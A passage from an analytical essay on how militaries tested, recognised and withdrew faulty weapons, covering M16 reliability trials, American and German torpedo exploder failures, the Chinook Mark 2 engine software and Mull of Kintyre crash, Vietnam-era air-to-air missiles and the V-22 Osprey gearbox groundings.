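The factory tests had a different bias, toward passing rifles. Colt fired 30 rounds through each rifle, and a rifle that jammed once in 200 rounds on average would still pass 86 percent of the time. The team found that Colt made this test even easier. It could fire 20 rounds first and count them only if nothing went wrong. Each rifle also had to fire within a set range of shots per minute, and Colt could bring a rifle that failed back into range by adding or removing oil. The rules let Colt resubmit rejected rifles with no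 fixed limit.

The Panama test came closest to conditions in Vietnam. In January 1968 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Defense Department organization, fired about 5,700 rounds from each rifle on beaches, in swamps, in rain forest and in dust. It counted every malfunction, including the 11 percent in which the bolt failed to stay open after the last round. The soldier could clear 80 percent of the malfunctions at once. Another 17 percent took more work with the tools he normally had, and 3 percent needed an armorer. Counting only the last two groups gives a rate of roughly one malfunction in 1,500 rounds, which would meet the Army's standard. The team warned against relying on that distinction, since even a jam that takes a moment to clear can be serious in a fight.

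The powder also accounts for part of the low figure. In the Panama test, rifles malfunctioned once in 512 rounds with ball powder and once in 208 with stick powder. All of them had been repaired with the new buffer, so the test does not show how often the rifles soldiers carried in 1966 jammed.

The malfunctions also came in clusters. With ball powder, an M16 had about an 11 percent chance of a stoppage in its first 100 rounds. After a first malfunction, the chance of a second within the next 100 rounds was about 32 percent. For the M14, the chances were 18 and 28 percent, which is why the team found the M16 better up to the first failure and the M14 better afterward. An average of 296 rounds doesn't show how much more likely a rifle was to jam once it had already jammed.

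The same data help assess the Army's habit of blaming malfunctions on dirty rifles. In training at Fort Polk, Louisiana, observers attributed 92 of 118 malfunctions to inadequate cleaning. In Panama, frequent cleaning generally helped the rifles without chromed chambers. But cleaning and oiling also made the rifles fire about 74 rounds a minute faster, and faster firing caused some kinds of malfunction. The team concluded that it had too little data to say how often soldiers should clean their rifles.

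The team judged the M16 reliable overall, about as good as the M14, with considerable room for improvement. Although this was an Army study, the team published the Panama figure that embarrassed the Army most. Its main proposal, to judge each lot of 1,000 rifles by its total malfunctions, was sensible. The factory was already firing about 30,000 rounds from each lot, but nobody was using the total this way. A proposed specification called for an average of at least 2,400 rounds per malfunction. A lot that just met it would have about 12 or 13 malfunctions in 30,000 rounds, and a lot half as reliable would have about 25. Without additional test firing, the Army could reject every lot with 20 or more malfunctions, which would reject the first lot about 3 percent of the time and the second about 87 percent of the time.

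### When the evidence was enough, and what a test would have cost

How many tests it takes to expose a fault depends on how often the fault appears. If a fraction *p* of weapons fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. At the 70 percent failure rate of the drop tests, three tests have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If 10 percent of weapons detonate prematurely, it takes 29 shots to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen, and if 2 percent do, it takes 149.

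The Bureau's argument that it could not afford more tests is therefore strongest for premature explosions. At about $10,000 a torpedo, 29 live shots would have cost $290,000, almost six times Newport's yearly research budget. Practice shots with the real exploder and no warhead would have been far cheaper, but the Bureau's secrecy ruled them out. The evidence on premature explosions never became clear, but the physicist's 1939 warning that Newport was not testing the exploder properly was reason enough to order better trials, even though it did not show how often the exploder would fail in combat.

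A few tests could have exposed the other two faults. Every Mark 14 ran deep, so a single shot through a net could show this, and a few more could rule out a fluke. Lockwood's net test of June 1942 took three shots, by which time submarines had already fired about $8 million worth of torpedoes in combat. A drop test of the firing pin would have used up no torpedoes, whereas Tinosa fired about $150,000 worth at one ship.

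Something was clearly wrong in the first weeks of the war. Matthews reports that submarines defending Luzon, in the Philippines, made 45 attacks with at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. By Alden's corrected figures, about 29 percent of torpedo attacks over the whole war sank a ship, a rate that would have produced 13 sinkings in 45 attacks. But bad luck, inexperienced captains and bad torpedoes would each have produced much the same totals. The totals were reason enough to test the torpedo immediately, but not to conclude that it was defective.

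NavWeaps faults the Bureau for its reluctance "to accept good evidence of defects". That criticism is fair for deep running from June 20, 1942, when Lockwood's net test produced the first good evidence, but less fair for duds, which the official count obscured until Tinosa and Haddock returned. Given the figures officials had, their doubts before mid-1942 are at least understandable. But the Bureau could have obtained better figures at any time from 1938 on.

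The Bureau also asked for less evidence when a result was good. It adopted the magnetic exploder after one or two live shots, only one of them certainly a success. Later in the war, according to the Naval Submarine League, the Bureau required a new radio fuze for antiaircraft shells to work at least half the time before production, and it was satisfied when the fuze brought down three target drones in a row. A fuze that worked exactly half the time would succeed three times in a row in one of every eight such tests.

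The Army knew enough about the M16's fast firing by December 1965, after Colt and Frankford Arsenal had compared the two powders. The comparison did not depend on soldiers' reports and cost little more than the ammunition.

It took longer to gather evidence that rusty chambers were making cartridge cases stick. By the fall of 1966, according to Defense Media Network, units in Vietnam were complaining of "excessive stoppages and malfunctions". Their reports could not establish whether rust or dirt was to blame, but a simple test could. When the Army eventually soaked rifles in salt water and stored them in hot, humid conditions, the plain chambers became pitted and the chromed ones resisted pitting. The Army could have run this test with a few rifles and a tank of salt water at any time after the first report.

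## Who had the power to stop

Evidence of a defect can get a weapon withdrawn or fixed only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. In December 1965, Frankford Arsenal confirmed that ball powder made the M16 malfunction more often, but it could only report the result, not order troops to stop using the powder. Faults may have lasted because the people who saw them lacked the power to order a stop. If so, faulty weapons should have left service quickly wherever their users had that power.

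The commander of Germany's submarines could tell his captains which firing device to use, but he could not repair it. Two American admirals had the same torpedo and were equally free to disable part of it, but one did so about nine months after the other. A British military test center could halt its own flights in a helicopter but not the air force's.

### Germany's two faulty pistols

Karl Dönitz commanded the German submarines, or U-boats, but did not control their torpedoes. The navy's Torpedo Inspectorate supervised them and its Torpedo Trials Institute tested them. Together, these two bodies were the design office. Dönitz could decide how his captains used a torpedo, including the choice of "pistol", the device Americans called an exploder. Like the Mark 14, a German torpedo could explode on hitting a hull or in response to a ship's magnetism.

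Magnetic and impact pistols both failed early in the war. In September 1939 the submarine U-39 fired three magnetic torpedoes at the aircraft carrier Ark Royal. According to Nedelchev's *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis*, all three exploded too soon and gave away the submarine's position, and British destroyers sank it. Days later the captain of U-29, who had also had trouble with magnetic pistols, used impact pistols and sank the carrier Courageous. But in October three impact torpedoes from U-56 hit the battleship Nelson and broke up without exploding.

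Even Germany's most celebrated submarine attack came close to failure that same month. Günther Prien took U-47 into Scapa Flow, the British fleet's main base, and sank the battleship Royal Oak at anchor, but he fired seven torpedoes to get two hits, according to *Wolves Without Teeth*, a thesis on the torpedo crisis (Wright, 2010). Wright concludes that three of the first four were duds, because torpedoes that missed would have exploded against the rocky shore. Prien recorded the failures in his log, but the public celebrations left them out. By early November Dönitz was telling the naval high command that at least 30 percent of his torpedoes were duds, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site.

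In the first year of the war Dönitz banned the magnetic pistol, allowed it again when the Inspectorate assured him that it would work, and then banned it again. The worst failures came in April 1940, when about 30 U-boats took up positions to protect the German invasion of Norway. The Inspectorate had told Dönitz that the far north would not affect the magnetic pistol, but many torpedoes exploded early. On April 11, after two days of failures, Dönitz told his captains to rely more on impact pistols. Four days later, near Narvik, Prien fired eight impact torpedoes at British transports that were lying still and overlapped in his sights, but he hit nothing.

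The navy then found that its electric torpedo, the G7e, ran about six feet deeper than set, so a torpedo with an impact pistol could pass under its target. Dönitz went back to magnetic firing except near the fjords, where he believed the surroundings disturbed the magnetic pistol most.

Dönitz's war diary, which the U-boat Archive has published in English, records how he responded to the torpedo failures. On April 19 Prien fired two torpedoes at the battleship Warspite from 900 meters, and neither exploded. Dönitz suspected that the British had demagnetized the ship. Two professors told him by telephone that demagnetizing a battleship would be extraordinarily difficult. He was "not quite convinced", and on April 21 he ordered captains to set torpedoes for a depth of 5 meters against battleships, so that even a torpedo that ran 3 meters too deep would hit the hull.

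He also had U-30 fire two electric torpedoes set to run only 2 meters deep, to see whether they would break the surface and endanger the boat. Neither did, so he allowed that setting for electric torpedoes. His staff could run such a test and issue an order based on the result within days, while the American Bureau of Ordnance took weeks to accept the results of Lockwood's net firings.

But issuing orders so quickly created a new problem. Changing a pistol meant a long reloading job that crews could not always do at sea, and Dönitz wrote that "frequent contradictory orders" were burdening his commanders. He blamed the Inspectorate's "almost daily new discoveries" about defects in its own torpedo, and concluded that the Inspectorate had no reliable information on any aspect of the G7e.

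Each of these partial stops moved crews from one faulty pistol to the other. Dönitz had all the authority he needed over his captains, but he could not give them a working torpedo because he did not know what was wrong with it. Prien sighted a convoy the day after his attack on the Warspite and let it pass. He later told Dönitz he could not be expected to fight "with a dummy rifle". Weapons and Warfare reports that Dönitz eventually recalled the whole submarine force, the broadest stop he could order, but could not keep it in port for long. Wright dates the return to the Atlantic to May.

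### A court-martial and a leaking chamber

Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, appointed a commission to investigate in April 1940. The commission reported in late July that the submarines had received a new magnetic pistol before it had undergone the necessary trials. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Trials Institute had test-fired the impact pistol only twice, in 1928, before fitting it to every torpedo.

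A court-martial sentenced Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, the Institute's longtime head, and two of his principal associates. Nedelchev says those convicted went to prison. Milford counts four officers court-martialed, which is consistent with three convictions if the court acquitted one.

Weapons and Warfare argues that responsibility extended above the Institute. In its account, Vice Admiral Friedrich Götting, head of the Inspectorate, discovered before the war that the torpedoes were defective and twice sent urgent warnings to Raeder and his staff, who ignored them. One officer called the trial "a travesty of justice" because the Institute alone took the blame. If the account is right, Götting could only warn, and Raeder, who could have acted on the warnings, later appointed the commission.

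The site cites no documents for Götting's warnings, so the charge needs caution. Wright partly supports it, since his analysis of the crisis includes the Inspectorate's prewar efforts to uncover failures. But the Inspectorate also gave Dönitz the false assurance about northern waters. By then it had a new leader, Vice Admiral Kummetz, who had arrived in December 1939. Whatever Götting knew, either it did not reach the people advising Dönitz or they did not believe it.

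The depth fault persisted after the punishment. On January 30, 1942, the crew of U-94 examined their torpedoes in the mid-Atlantic and found too much air pressure in the balance chamber. A valve in this chamber controlled depth by balancing the pressure of the sea against the pressure inside, so extra air made the torpedo run deeper. Sea pressure rises by about a tenth of an atmosphere per meter, so less than a fifth of an atmosphere of extra pressure would account for an error of six feet.

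Submerged U-boats repeatedly released compressed air, which raised the pressure on board, and air leaked into many of the torpedoes' chambers. Off Norway, some boats had stayed submerged for up to 20 hours a day. A torpedo fired on a test range would probably have had normal pressure in its chamber, which helps explain why trials ashore had not found the cause.

The crew radioed their finding home, and the Inspector ordered checks on every submarine in port. Half of the torpedoes had the same problem. Raeder summed up the results in a memorandum on February 9, 1942, about 22 months after the Norwegian failures and 18 months after the commission's report. An improved pistol that worked both magnetically and on contact did not arrive until December.

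### Nimitz and Christie

American submarine commanders had a simpler choice with the Mark 14 torpedo. They could switch off the exploder's magnetic feature and rely on the contact mechanism, which had its own fault but did not explode short of the target. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Bureau of Ordnance itself recommended this for some shots on April 27, 1943, when it warned of premature explosions at depth settings of 12 feet or less.

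In early May the Bureau proposed a different remedy to Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations. It estimated that the exploder would be 10 to 30 percent more effective if the torpedo armed after 700 yards instead of 450 and captains observed a list of other limits. King rejected the longer distance and agreed with Lockwood that the navy should replace the exploder.

Admiral Nimitz's order of June 24 ended the argument for the Pacific Fleet. He told the Bureau that the exploder was "ineffective" and that captains could not practicably select the conditions the Bureau recommended for its use. The formula the Bureau later sent to the fleet illustrates the problem. A captain had to consider his magnetic latitude, the target's course, width and draft, whether its crew had demagnetized it, and the torpedo's depth setting. Few captains could have known all that at a periscope. Nimitz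 replaced the Bureau's partial stop, which captains could not carry out, with a complete one that took a single adjustment before firing. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, premature explosions then ceased.

The order did not apply to every American submarine in the Pacific. Those based in Australia were outside Nimitz's authority, in a separate command that Lockwood had led before he moved to Pearl Harbor. Its new commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, an experienced torpedo designer, told his captains to keep using the magnetic feature.

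Christie was not satisfied with the magnetic exploder, but according to *Torpedoes*, he feared it might become "a dead issue for the war" if his command also switched it off. He trusted careful use and maintenance to produce acceptable results until the Bureau improved it.

Christie's captains lost targets because of that decision. In September 1943 Commander Hottle of the submarine Grouper recommended switching the feature off, complaining in his patrol report of "spoiling good chances just to prove that a really useless mechanism" could work a fair proportion of the time. Christie's boats also operated in southern waters, where the exploder performed poorly. His command gave up the feature in March 1944, about nine months after Nimitz's order.

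Christie's fear proved reasonable. The Bureau had modified exploders ready by the fall of 1943, but submariners distrusted them, and the device received no service tests after April 1944. When the war ended, two new magnetic exploders were ready for fleet trials that had not taken place. A stop with no agreed way to resume can end work on a promising idea, which gives people who believe in the idea a reason to resist.

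Christie's solution was still a bad one, because it used combat patrols to test the exploder. The patrols were also poor tests, since a captain could mistake a premature explosion for a hit. The Bureau had arranged for four other research organizations to work on the exploder, and they could have developed it without risking submarines.

Both commands had the same exploder and much the same evidence, so neither the exploder nor the evidence explains the gap between the two orders. Christie had as much power over his boats as Nimitz had over his, but he chose not to use it. King could have overruled him, but the exploder stayed in use in Australia for ten months after King agreed that it needed replacing.

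### A test center without a veto

In Britain, professional testers raised the alarm, but the operating forces wanted to carry on. In the early 1990s, Boeing rebuilt the Royal Air Force's Chinook transport helicopters as the Mark 2. Each engine now had a computerized control system, FADEC (Full Authority Digital Electronic Control), whose software regulated the fuel. The military test center at Boscombe Down flew the Mark 2 to find out what it could safely do.

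The test center could only advise. It sent its findings to a project team in the Ministry of Defence, which made a recommendation to the Controller Aircraft, the official who certified new aircraft for military use. The Assistant Chief of the Air Staff then authorized the squadrons to fly. He was the RAF's sponsor for aircraft systems, so the final authorization came from the service that wanted the helicopter.

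On September 30, 1993, the superintendent of engineering systems at the Boscombe Down test center explained in a memo why the center refused to recommend release. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) published the memo, which called a flaw in the FADEC "positively dangerous." Boeing's own analysis had classed the FADEC software as safety critical. A second document confirmed that the memo was the center's formal position.

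The official account is less dramatic but agrees on the main point. *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), an independent review for the defence secretary, found that Boscombe Down could not support the release. Its testers had been unable to verify the software or adequately measure its unpredictable behavior, and they called the result an "unquantifiable risk". The testers had reported the defect, but the officials who released the helicopter did not accept that it made the aircraft unfit to fly.

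The testers also proposed ways to reduce the risk:

- Crews should check before flight that the system protecting the engines from running too fast was working.
- The helicopter should weigh no more than 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could still land acceptably if one engine failed.
- Crews should land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup mode or behaved strangely.
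- The "Engine Fail" warning might be false, in which case it should go out after 12 seconds.

Under the last of these, a pilot who saw an engine warning might have to wait 12 seconds to learn whether it was real.

The Controller Aircraft, Sir Donald Spiers, issued an interim release on November 9, 1993, and made these measures compulsory. The RAF issued its own release on November 22, according to the campaign website *chinook zd576 mull of kintyre 2 june 1994*. Both releases adopted Boscombe Down's safety measures, so Computer Weekly's statement that the RAF ignored Boscombe Down is true only of the center's refusal to recommend release.

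The two sides also disagree about what "interim" meant. Philip and colleagues describe limited early releases as a common practice when time and resources ran short, with restrictions that were lifted as trials progressed. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents most of the families affected by the 1994 crash, argues that crews were not supposed to rely on an interim release at all. The campaign has published an internal memo recommending that the RAF ground the fleet because of "the inadequate standard of the safety critical software".

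### Why the test flights stopped and the squadrons flew on

Boscombe Down had the power to stop its own flying and used it. According to the campaign website, the center grounded its Mark 2s from March 7 to April 20, 1994, and again on June 1. Philip and colleagues confirm that it suspended flying several times, including in June, while the manufacturers answered technical questions raised by the tests. Philip and colleagues regard such suspensions as normal in a trials program. The June suspension ended in October, when the testers accepted the manufacturers' answers and asked for no new limits.

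The RAF's formal reason for continuing to fly was that the suspensions covered only the tests. The squadrons had a valid release and could continue within its limits.

The RAF also had a practical reason for keeping the Chinooks flying while it was still getting to know what was essentially a new aircraft. The rebuilding program had removed helicopters from the squadrons and was returning them late, and Philip and colleagues call the changeover "fraught and to some degree chaotic". In Northern Ireland, the army had moved most of its troops by helicopter since 1988, after a terrorist attack on one of its buses.

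Some officers saw the testers as the problem. Campaign4Change quotes a draft memo that a senior RAF officer signed days after the June 1994 crash, in which he treated Boscombe Down's technical warning as a threat to morale. He contrasted the testers' stance with the front line's efforts to bring the helicopter into service, and complained that their stance "does nothing to engender aircrew confidence in the aircraft".

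Two parliamentary committees later reached different conclusions about the Mark 2. In 1998 the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded that the fleet appeared to be operating reasonably safely and reliably. Two years later the Public Accounts Committee found the ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing and criticized the lack of independent verification. The first committee relied on the fleet's record of accidents and unplanned maintenance, and the second on how the ministry had bought and checked the software. Both findings can be right, because a helicopter with a fault that rarely appears can have a good record for a few years. The Mark 2 received its full release in September 1998, nearly five years after the interim one, once the manufacturer had updated the software.

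### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On June 2, 1994, the day after Boscombe Down stopped its test flights, Chinook Mark 2 ZD576 hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland. All 29 people on board died: four crew members and 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community. The cause of the crash remains disputed, and the engine software may have had nothing to do with it.

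Investigators had little evidence because the helicopter had no voice or data recorder and fire destroyed or damaged much of the wreckage. The civilian investigator found that both engines had been operating normally and saw no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in the radar altimeter. But he could not verify that the aircraft had been in working order before it struck the hill.

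The RAF's board of inquiry thought the most probable cause was that the crew had chosen too shallow a climb to clear the high ground, but it did not find them negligent. Two senior officers who reviewed its report found both pilots "negligent to a gross degree", although RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". In 1996 a Scottish court inquiry could not determine the cause. A House of Lords committee rejected the negligence finding in 2002. Philip and colleagues recommended setting it aside in 2011, and it no longer stands. They declined to name a cause.

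The two reviewing officers were also responsible for keeping the Mark 2 in operation, and the Public Accounts Committee questioned whether they could appear objective. The ministry denied any conflict of interest. The committee's concern was reasonable, because a finding against the pilots spared the RAF hard questions about its decision to fly the helicopter.

Accounts still differ on how much the crash investigators knew about the software. TechTarget's *RAF Justice*, a dossier from Computer Weekly, contends that they were unaware of key FADEC problems. Philip and colleagues say the board did look into the system's problems but left them out of its report because it lacked evidence of a malfunction. According to the campaign's *Chinook families mourn death of RAF chief test pilot*, former RAF test pilot Robert Burke told the House of Lords in 2001 that his superiors had ordered him to stop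 helping the investigators.

The families began a joint campaign in 2024, the year a BBC documentary revealed that the ministry had sealed files on the crash until 2094. The government refused a public inquiry. It called the crash "a tragic accident" and considered six earlier inquiries sufficient, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years* (2025). On July 14, 2026, the High Court decided that the families had brought their challenge too late, according to the campaign's *How To Get Involved*.

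Andy Burnham spoke about the families in Parliament on the day of the ruling, days before he became prime minister. In September the families wrote to every Labour MP, asking them to press Burnham for a meeting and a judge-led review. Baker (2026), in *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM*, reports their objection that the ministry "cannot be allowed to mark its own homework". The ministry planned to present its own report to Parliament that autumn. In late November the campaign was still using its home page, *Join The Campaign Today*, to call for an independent review.

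The families also say that no inquiry has considered the full evidence on the Mark 2's airworthiness. Two parliamentary committees examined the engine software, but neither set out to establish the cause of the crash. The 2011 review had no power to compel witnesses.

### Which kind of power made a difference

The table compares how long the faults lasted after the wartime failures or, in the Chinook's case, after the testers' memo.

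| Fault | Who could order a stop | Time to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| German magnetic pistol off Norway | Dönitz | Two days to the first partial stop, but the other pistol failed too |
| German depth control | Dönitz could change settings, but the design office had to find the cause | About 22 months until the cause was clear |
| American magnetic exploder, Pacific Fleet | Nimitz | About 10 months |
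| American magnetic exploder, Australian bases | Christie | About 19 months |
| Chinook Mark 2 engine software | Controller Aircraft and the RAF | No stop, but limits on use after about six weeks |

The only real stops in the table were ordered by commanders whose forces used the weapons, but commanders with much the same authority took anywhere from two days to 19 months to act. Dönitz acted as soon as his boats reported failures, without waiting for an explanation. Nimitz acted after the Bureau had spent months proposing adjustments. Giving users the power to stop did not protect Christie's captains, because Christie had helped to design torpedoes and wanted this one to succeed.

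The right to test a weapon mattered as much as the right to stop using it. Lockwood measured the Mark 14's depth without the Bureau's approval, which the Naval Submarine League calls a risk to his career, and the crew of U-94 found the leaking chambers by opening their torpedoes. These users found in a few days what the design offices had missed for years. A commander who can stop a weapon but cannot examine it may end up issuing a new order every few days, as Dönitz did in April 1940.

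Boscombe Down used its authority as a tester to get safety limits within six weeks, and these probably made the Chinook safer to fly. It did not get the helicopter's use stopped, but we cannot conclude from this case that a tester's veto would have been better. The engines seem to have worked on the day of the crash, and the center itself resumed flying four months later without asking for new limits. A veto in 1993 might have kept the Mark 2 out of service for years and left the troops who depended on it worse off.

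The evidence that punishment helps is the weakest. After Germany convicted its torpedo officials, the depth fault lasted until a submarine crew happened to find its cause. The U.S. Navy prosecuted nobody at Newport, yet it corrected its captains' depth settings within eight months of entering the war. The comparison is not quite fair, because every Mark 14 ran deep, while the German fault affected about half of the torpedoes and depended on how long a boat had been submerged. In Britain, the blame fell on two dead pilots. The ministry defended that finding for 16 years, and the finding gave nobody a reason to re-examine how the helicopter had entered service.

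## Whether there was a substitute, and what stopping cost

Dönitz could ban either of his torpedo pistols, but his crews then had to use the other, which was also faulty. The lack of a good substitute only partly explains how long militaries took to stop using defective weapons. One of the longest delays involved a feature that crews could have switched off, and one of the quickest stops took away a vehicle that the British Army could not replace.

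### Torpedoes in short supply

No American admiral could have withdrawn the Mark 14 altogether in early 1942. Factories were then making only 60 submarine torpedoes a month, according to *Fizzling Fish and Hidebound Bureucrats*, an essay on the amateur site Military History Online. Boats sailed with about two-thirds of a full load, and captains earned praise for bringing torpedoes home. Zimmerman counts 1,442 torpedoes fired by the Pacific submarines in 1942, or about 120 a month, twice the rate at which factories were making them at the start of the year.

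The obvious substitute was the Mark 10, the older torpedo the Mark 14 was replacing. It was slower, had a smaller warhead and a shorter range, and ran four feet too deep, but its exploder had no magnetic part to fail. Only the old S-boats carried it as their standard weapon. It could keep those boats in action, but the Navy had too few Mark 10s to rearm the whole fleet.

Contact-only firing was a much better fallback because it needed no new torpedoes. Before August 1942 it would have achieved little, since a torpedo running ten feet too deep often passes under the hull. Once crews corrected the depth, switching off the magnetic feature meant losing only the chance of an explosion under the keel. Cox writes that nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked permission to do this and that their superiors refused. A torpedo shortage cannot explain the refusals. If anything, it was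 a reason to agree, because every premature explosion wasted a torpedo the Navy could hardly replace.

After the stop, every shot depended on the faulty firing pin, so some captains may have been worse off for the rest of that summer. But the order also exposed the pin's fault, which the fleet began to repair at the end of September. A comparison between a weapon and its fallback leaves out the chance that a stop will reveal other faults.

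### The M14 as a fallback for the M16

The infantry had a better substitute than the submariners did. The Army had made about 1.4 million M14s before production ended in 1964, many soldiers had trained on the rifle, and the Marines in Vietnam carried it until the spring of 1967. Its chamber had the chrome lining that the M16 lacked, so it was much less likely to rust in a humid climate.

Going back to the M14 would still have had drawbacks. The rifle was about a third heavier than the M16, and its cartridges weighed about twice as much, so a soldier could carry only about half as many rounds for the same weight. It was also hard to control on automatic fire. A division carrying both rifles would have needed two kinds of ammunition and two sets of spare parts.

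The 1968 Panama test suggests that replacing the M16 with the M14 would have gained little by then, since with ball powder the M16 was less likely than the M14 to jam in its first 100 rounds. But those M16s had the new buffer, so the test cannot show how the M14 compared with the unrepaired M16s of 1966.

When the Army approved the M16 for combat battalions in December 1965, it knew that ball powder caused malfunctions. It could have made the narrower choice of delaying the change by a few months, until the new buffer was ready. Stopping was easiest then, because the troops still had their M14s.

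### Missiles over Vietnam

American fighter crews had similar trouble with their missiles. From June 1965 to September 1968 they fired nearly 600 air-to-air missiles in about 360 engagements and shot down roughly one aircraft for every ten missiles, according to War on the Rocks, a defense publication. They destroyed two North Vietnamese aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten enemy aircraft for each loss in the Korean War.

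They used three main missiles. The Sparrow homed on radar reflections from the target, while the Sidewinder and the Falcon homed on its heat. Histories of the air war usually give the Sparrow and the Falcon about one kill in eleven launches each, and the Sidewinder about one in six.

The Falcon's designers had meant it to shoot down large bombers. Its heat sensor worked only when cold, and the missile carried only enough liquid nitrogen to cool it for about two minutes, so a pilot had to judge when he would get a shot. If he started cooling too early, the nitrogen ran out and the sensor stopped working. The missile also had no proximity fuse, which sets off a warhead as it passes close to a target, so it had to hit the aircraft.

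Colonel Robin Olds commanded the 8th Tactical Fighter Wing, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Brig. Gen. Robin Olds*. By the usual account, he fired four Falcon missiles in combat in 1967 without a hit. He then had the wing's Phantom fighters switched back to the Sidewinder. The newer Phantoms came wired for the Falcon, so Olds had mechanics rewire them without waiting for approval.

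Four misses were weak evidence by themselves. A missile that hits once in eleven launches will miss four times in a row about 68 percent of the time, and one that hits once in six will about 48 percent of the time. Olds could easily have had the same luck with Sidewinders. The Falcon's design was a better reason to reject it, because a pilot in a turning fight could seldom predict two minutes ahead when he would get a shot. Olds also had a familiar alternative that was at least as good, so he would have lost little if he was wrong about the Falcon.

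The Falcon sometimes worked. Weapons and Warfare quotes a Phantom pilot who dived after a fleeing MiG-17 and fired one from low altitude at 600 knots. He said the missile "worked perfectly" and flew up the MiG's tailpipe. But a weapon with a one-in-eleven record should produce a few successes, and they don't make it better than the Sidewinder.

The Sparrow could not be replaced in the same way, because the Phantom had no other missile that could hit a target from any direction or at long range. The aircraft also had no gun. After Korea, the American services came to believe that missiles had made guns and dogfights obsolete. The encyclopedia article *Ault Report* recounts that designers left guns off new fighters and that the Navy closed its last gunnery training unit in 1960. The services had given up the alternative to missiles before they had seen how the new missiles performed in a war.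 Some Air Force wings improvised by hanging gun pods under their Phantoms.

In 1968 the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its air-to-air missiles were performing poorly. His team of five spent about three months studying how the Navy bought, maintained and used them. It estimated that crews could expect about one kill for every ten attempts to fire. The team found problems at almost every stage, from manufacture and repair to the training of aircrews, who often fired when the missile had no chance of reaching its target.

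Ault's report led to the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as TOPGUN. The Navy kept its missiles, repaired them and taught its crews when to fire. Crews had caused some of the failures, as the Bureau of Ordnance had claimed about its torpedoes, but Ault's team reached that conclusion after examining the missiles too.

### The Osprey's gearboxes

The V-22 Osprey has a large rotor at each wingtip, each driven through a proprotor gearbox. A shaft through the wing lets one engine turn both rotors if the other engine fails, but it cannot help if a gearbox breaks. Defense One (2025) attributes recent crashes to two mechanical faults. A clutch can slip and then grip again with a sudden surge of power, and parts inside the gearbox can fail. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members.

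The services first tried a partial stop, grounding an undisclosed number of Ospreys in February 2023 until mechanics replaced a part connected with the clutch problem (Losey, 2023, *Undisclosed number of Ospreys grounded until clutch-related part fixed*). Nine months later a gearbox failure caused the crash off Japan, which killed all eight people on board. The services then grounded the whole fleet for more than three months.

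The Navy uses the Osprey to carry people, mail and urgent cargo to aircraft carriers. During the grounding, it turned to the C-2 Greyhound, the older airplane that the Osprey was replacing. *Navy surges aging C-2 Greyhound fleet amid V-22 Osprey grounding* (Correll, 2024) reported that the only remaining Greyhound squadron, with 15 aircraft, was covering both American coasts and the carriers deployed abroad. The Navy would not have had that option if the same accident had happened after the last Greyhound retired.

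The Marines had no close equivalent to the Osprey. The 31st Marine Expeditionary Unit, which operates in the western Pacific, lost the use of its 11 Ospreys during the grounding. *How the Osprey grounding affected a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific* (Loewenson, 2024) quotes the unit's commander as saying it could still carry out its missions, but with more difficulty. In peacetime that was tolerable. Ospreys were often unavailable anyway. Between 2020 and 2024, readiness averaged 50 percent in the Navy and in the Air Force's special operations command, and 60 percent in the Marine Corps, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025).

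NAVAIR lifted the grounding in March 2024 and replaced it with limits. *US, Japanese forces to resume Osprey flights in Japan after crash* (Yamaguchi, 2024) reported that crews in Japan would at first stay near their bases. In December 2024 the Navy added the gearbox rules based on flight hours. *Why the V-22 Osprey's Most Dangerous Risks Are Still Unfixed*, an article on the enthusiasts' site World War Wings, reported that crews also had to remain within 30 minutes of a safe landing place. The 30-minute limit makes sense if a failing gearbox gives some warning and the crew responds by landing before it breaks. The crew lost off Japan had flown on after repeated warnings of metal chips in the gearbox oil.

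The owners of the Osprey argue that these limits make it safe enough to fly. After a review that took more than two years, NAVAIR (2025) concluded that the aircraft was airworthy "under established controls". The Osprey is the only aircraft in the services that flies farther and faster than a helicopter and can land without a runway. The Marines received their 359th and last Osprey in July 2026, according to *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey* (Sampson, 2026), and they plan to fly the type until 2055.

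Some of the accident data support the militaries that kept the Osprey in service. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, lists 242 reported causes of serious accidents, of which 138 were human errors in operating the aircraft and 73 were materiel failures. Better gearboxes would not prevent most of the human errors. The Navy's version had no serious accident through fiscal year 2024.

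But the Marine Corps' rate of serious Osprey accidents rose from an average of about 8.6 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 to 13.9 in the following two years, and the Air Force's rose from about 51 to 89. The later rates are based on only 18 accidents, so chance may explain some of the rise. The Osprey's unresolved safety risks are a stronger argument against its owners. In June 2025 its program office had 28 such risks specific to the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. The office had studied gearbox risks before the crash off Japan, but according to the accident investigation it had not shared the findings.

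Head (2024), in *Flawed metal & failed communication*, traced the gearbox trouble to a persistent manufacturing problem with the metal, which also affects other aircraft. The Marines expect to fit improved gearboxes across their fleet by January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*. If the limits last until then, the aircraft will have flown under a temporary measure for almost nine years. There is a reasonable case for keeping the Osprey, but a much weaker one for taking so long to resolve risks that its own program office had identified, because the lack of a substitute made repairs more urgent.

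### Ajax

Ajax is a tracked armored reconnaissance vehicle that General Dynamics builds in south Wales for the British Army. According to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), the Army's efforts to replace its old reconnaissance vehicles go back to 1992.

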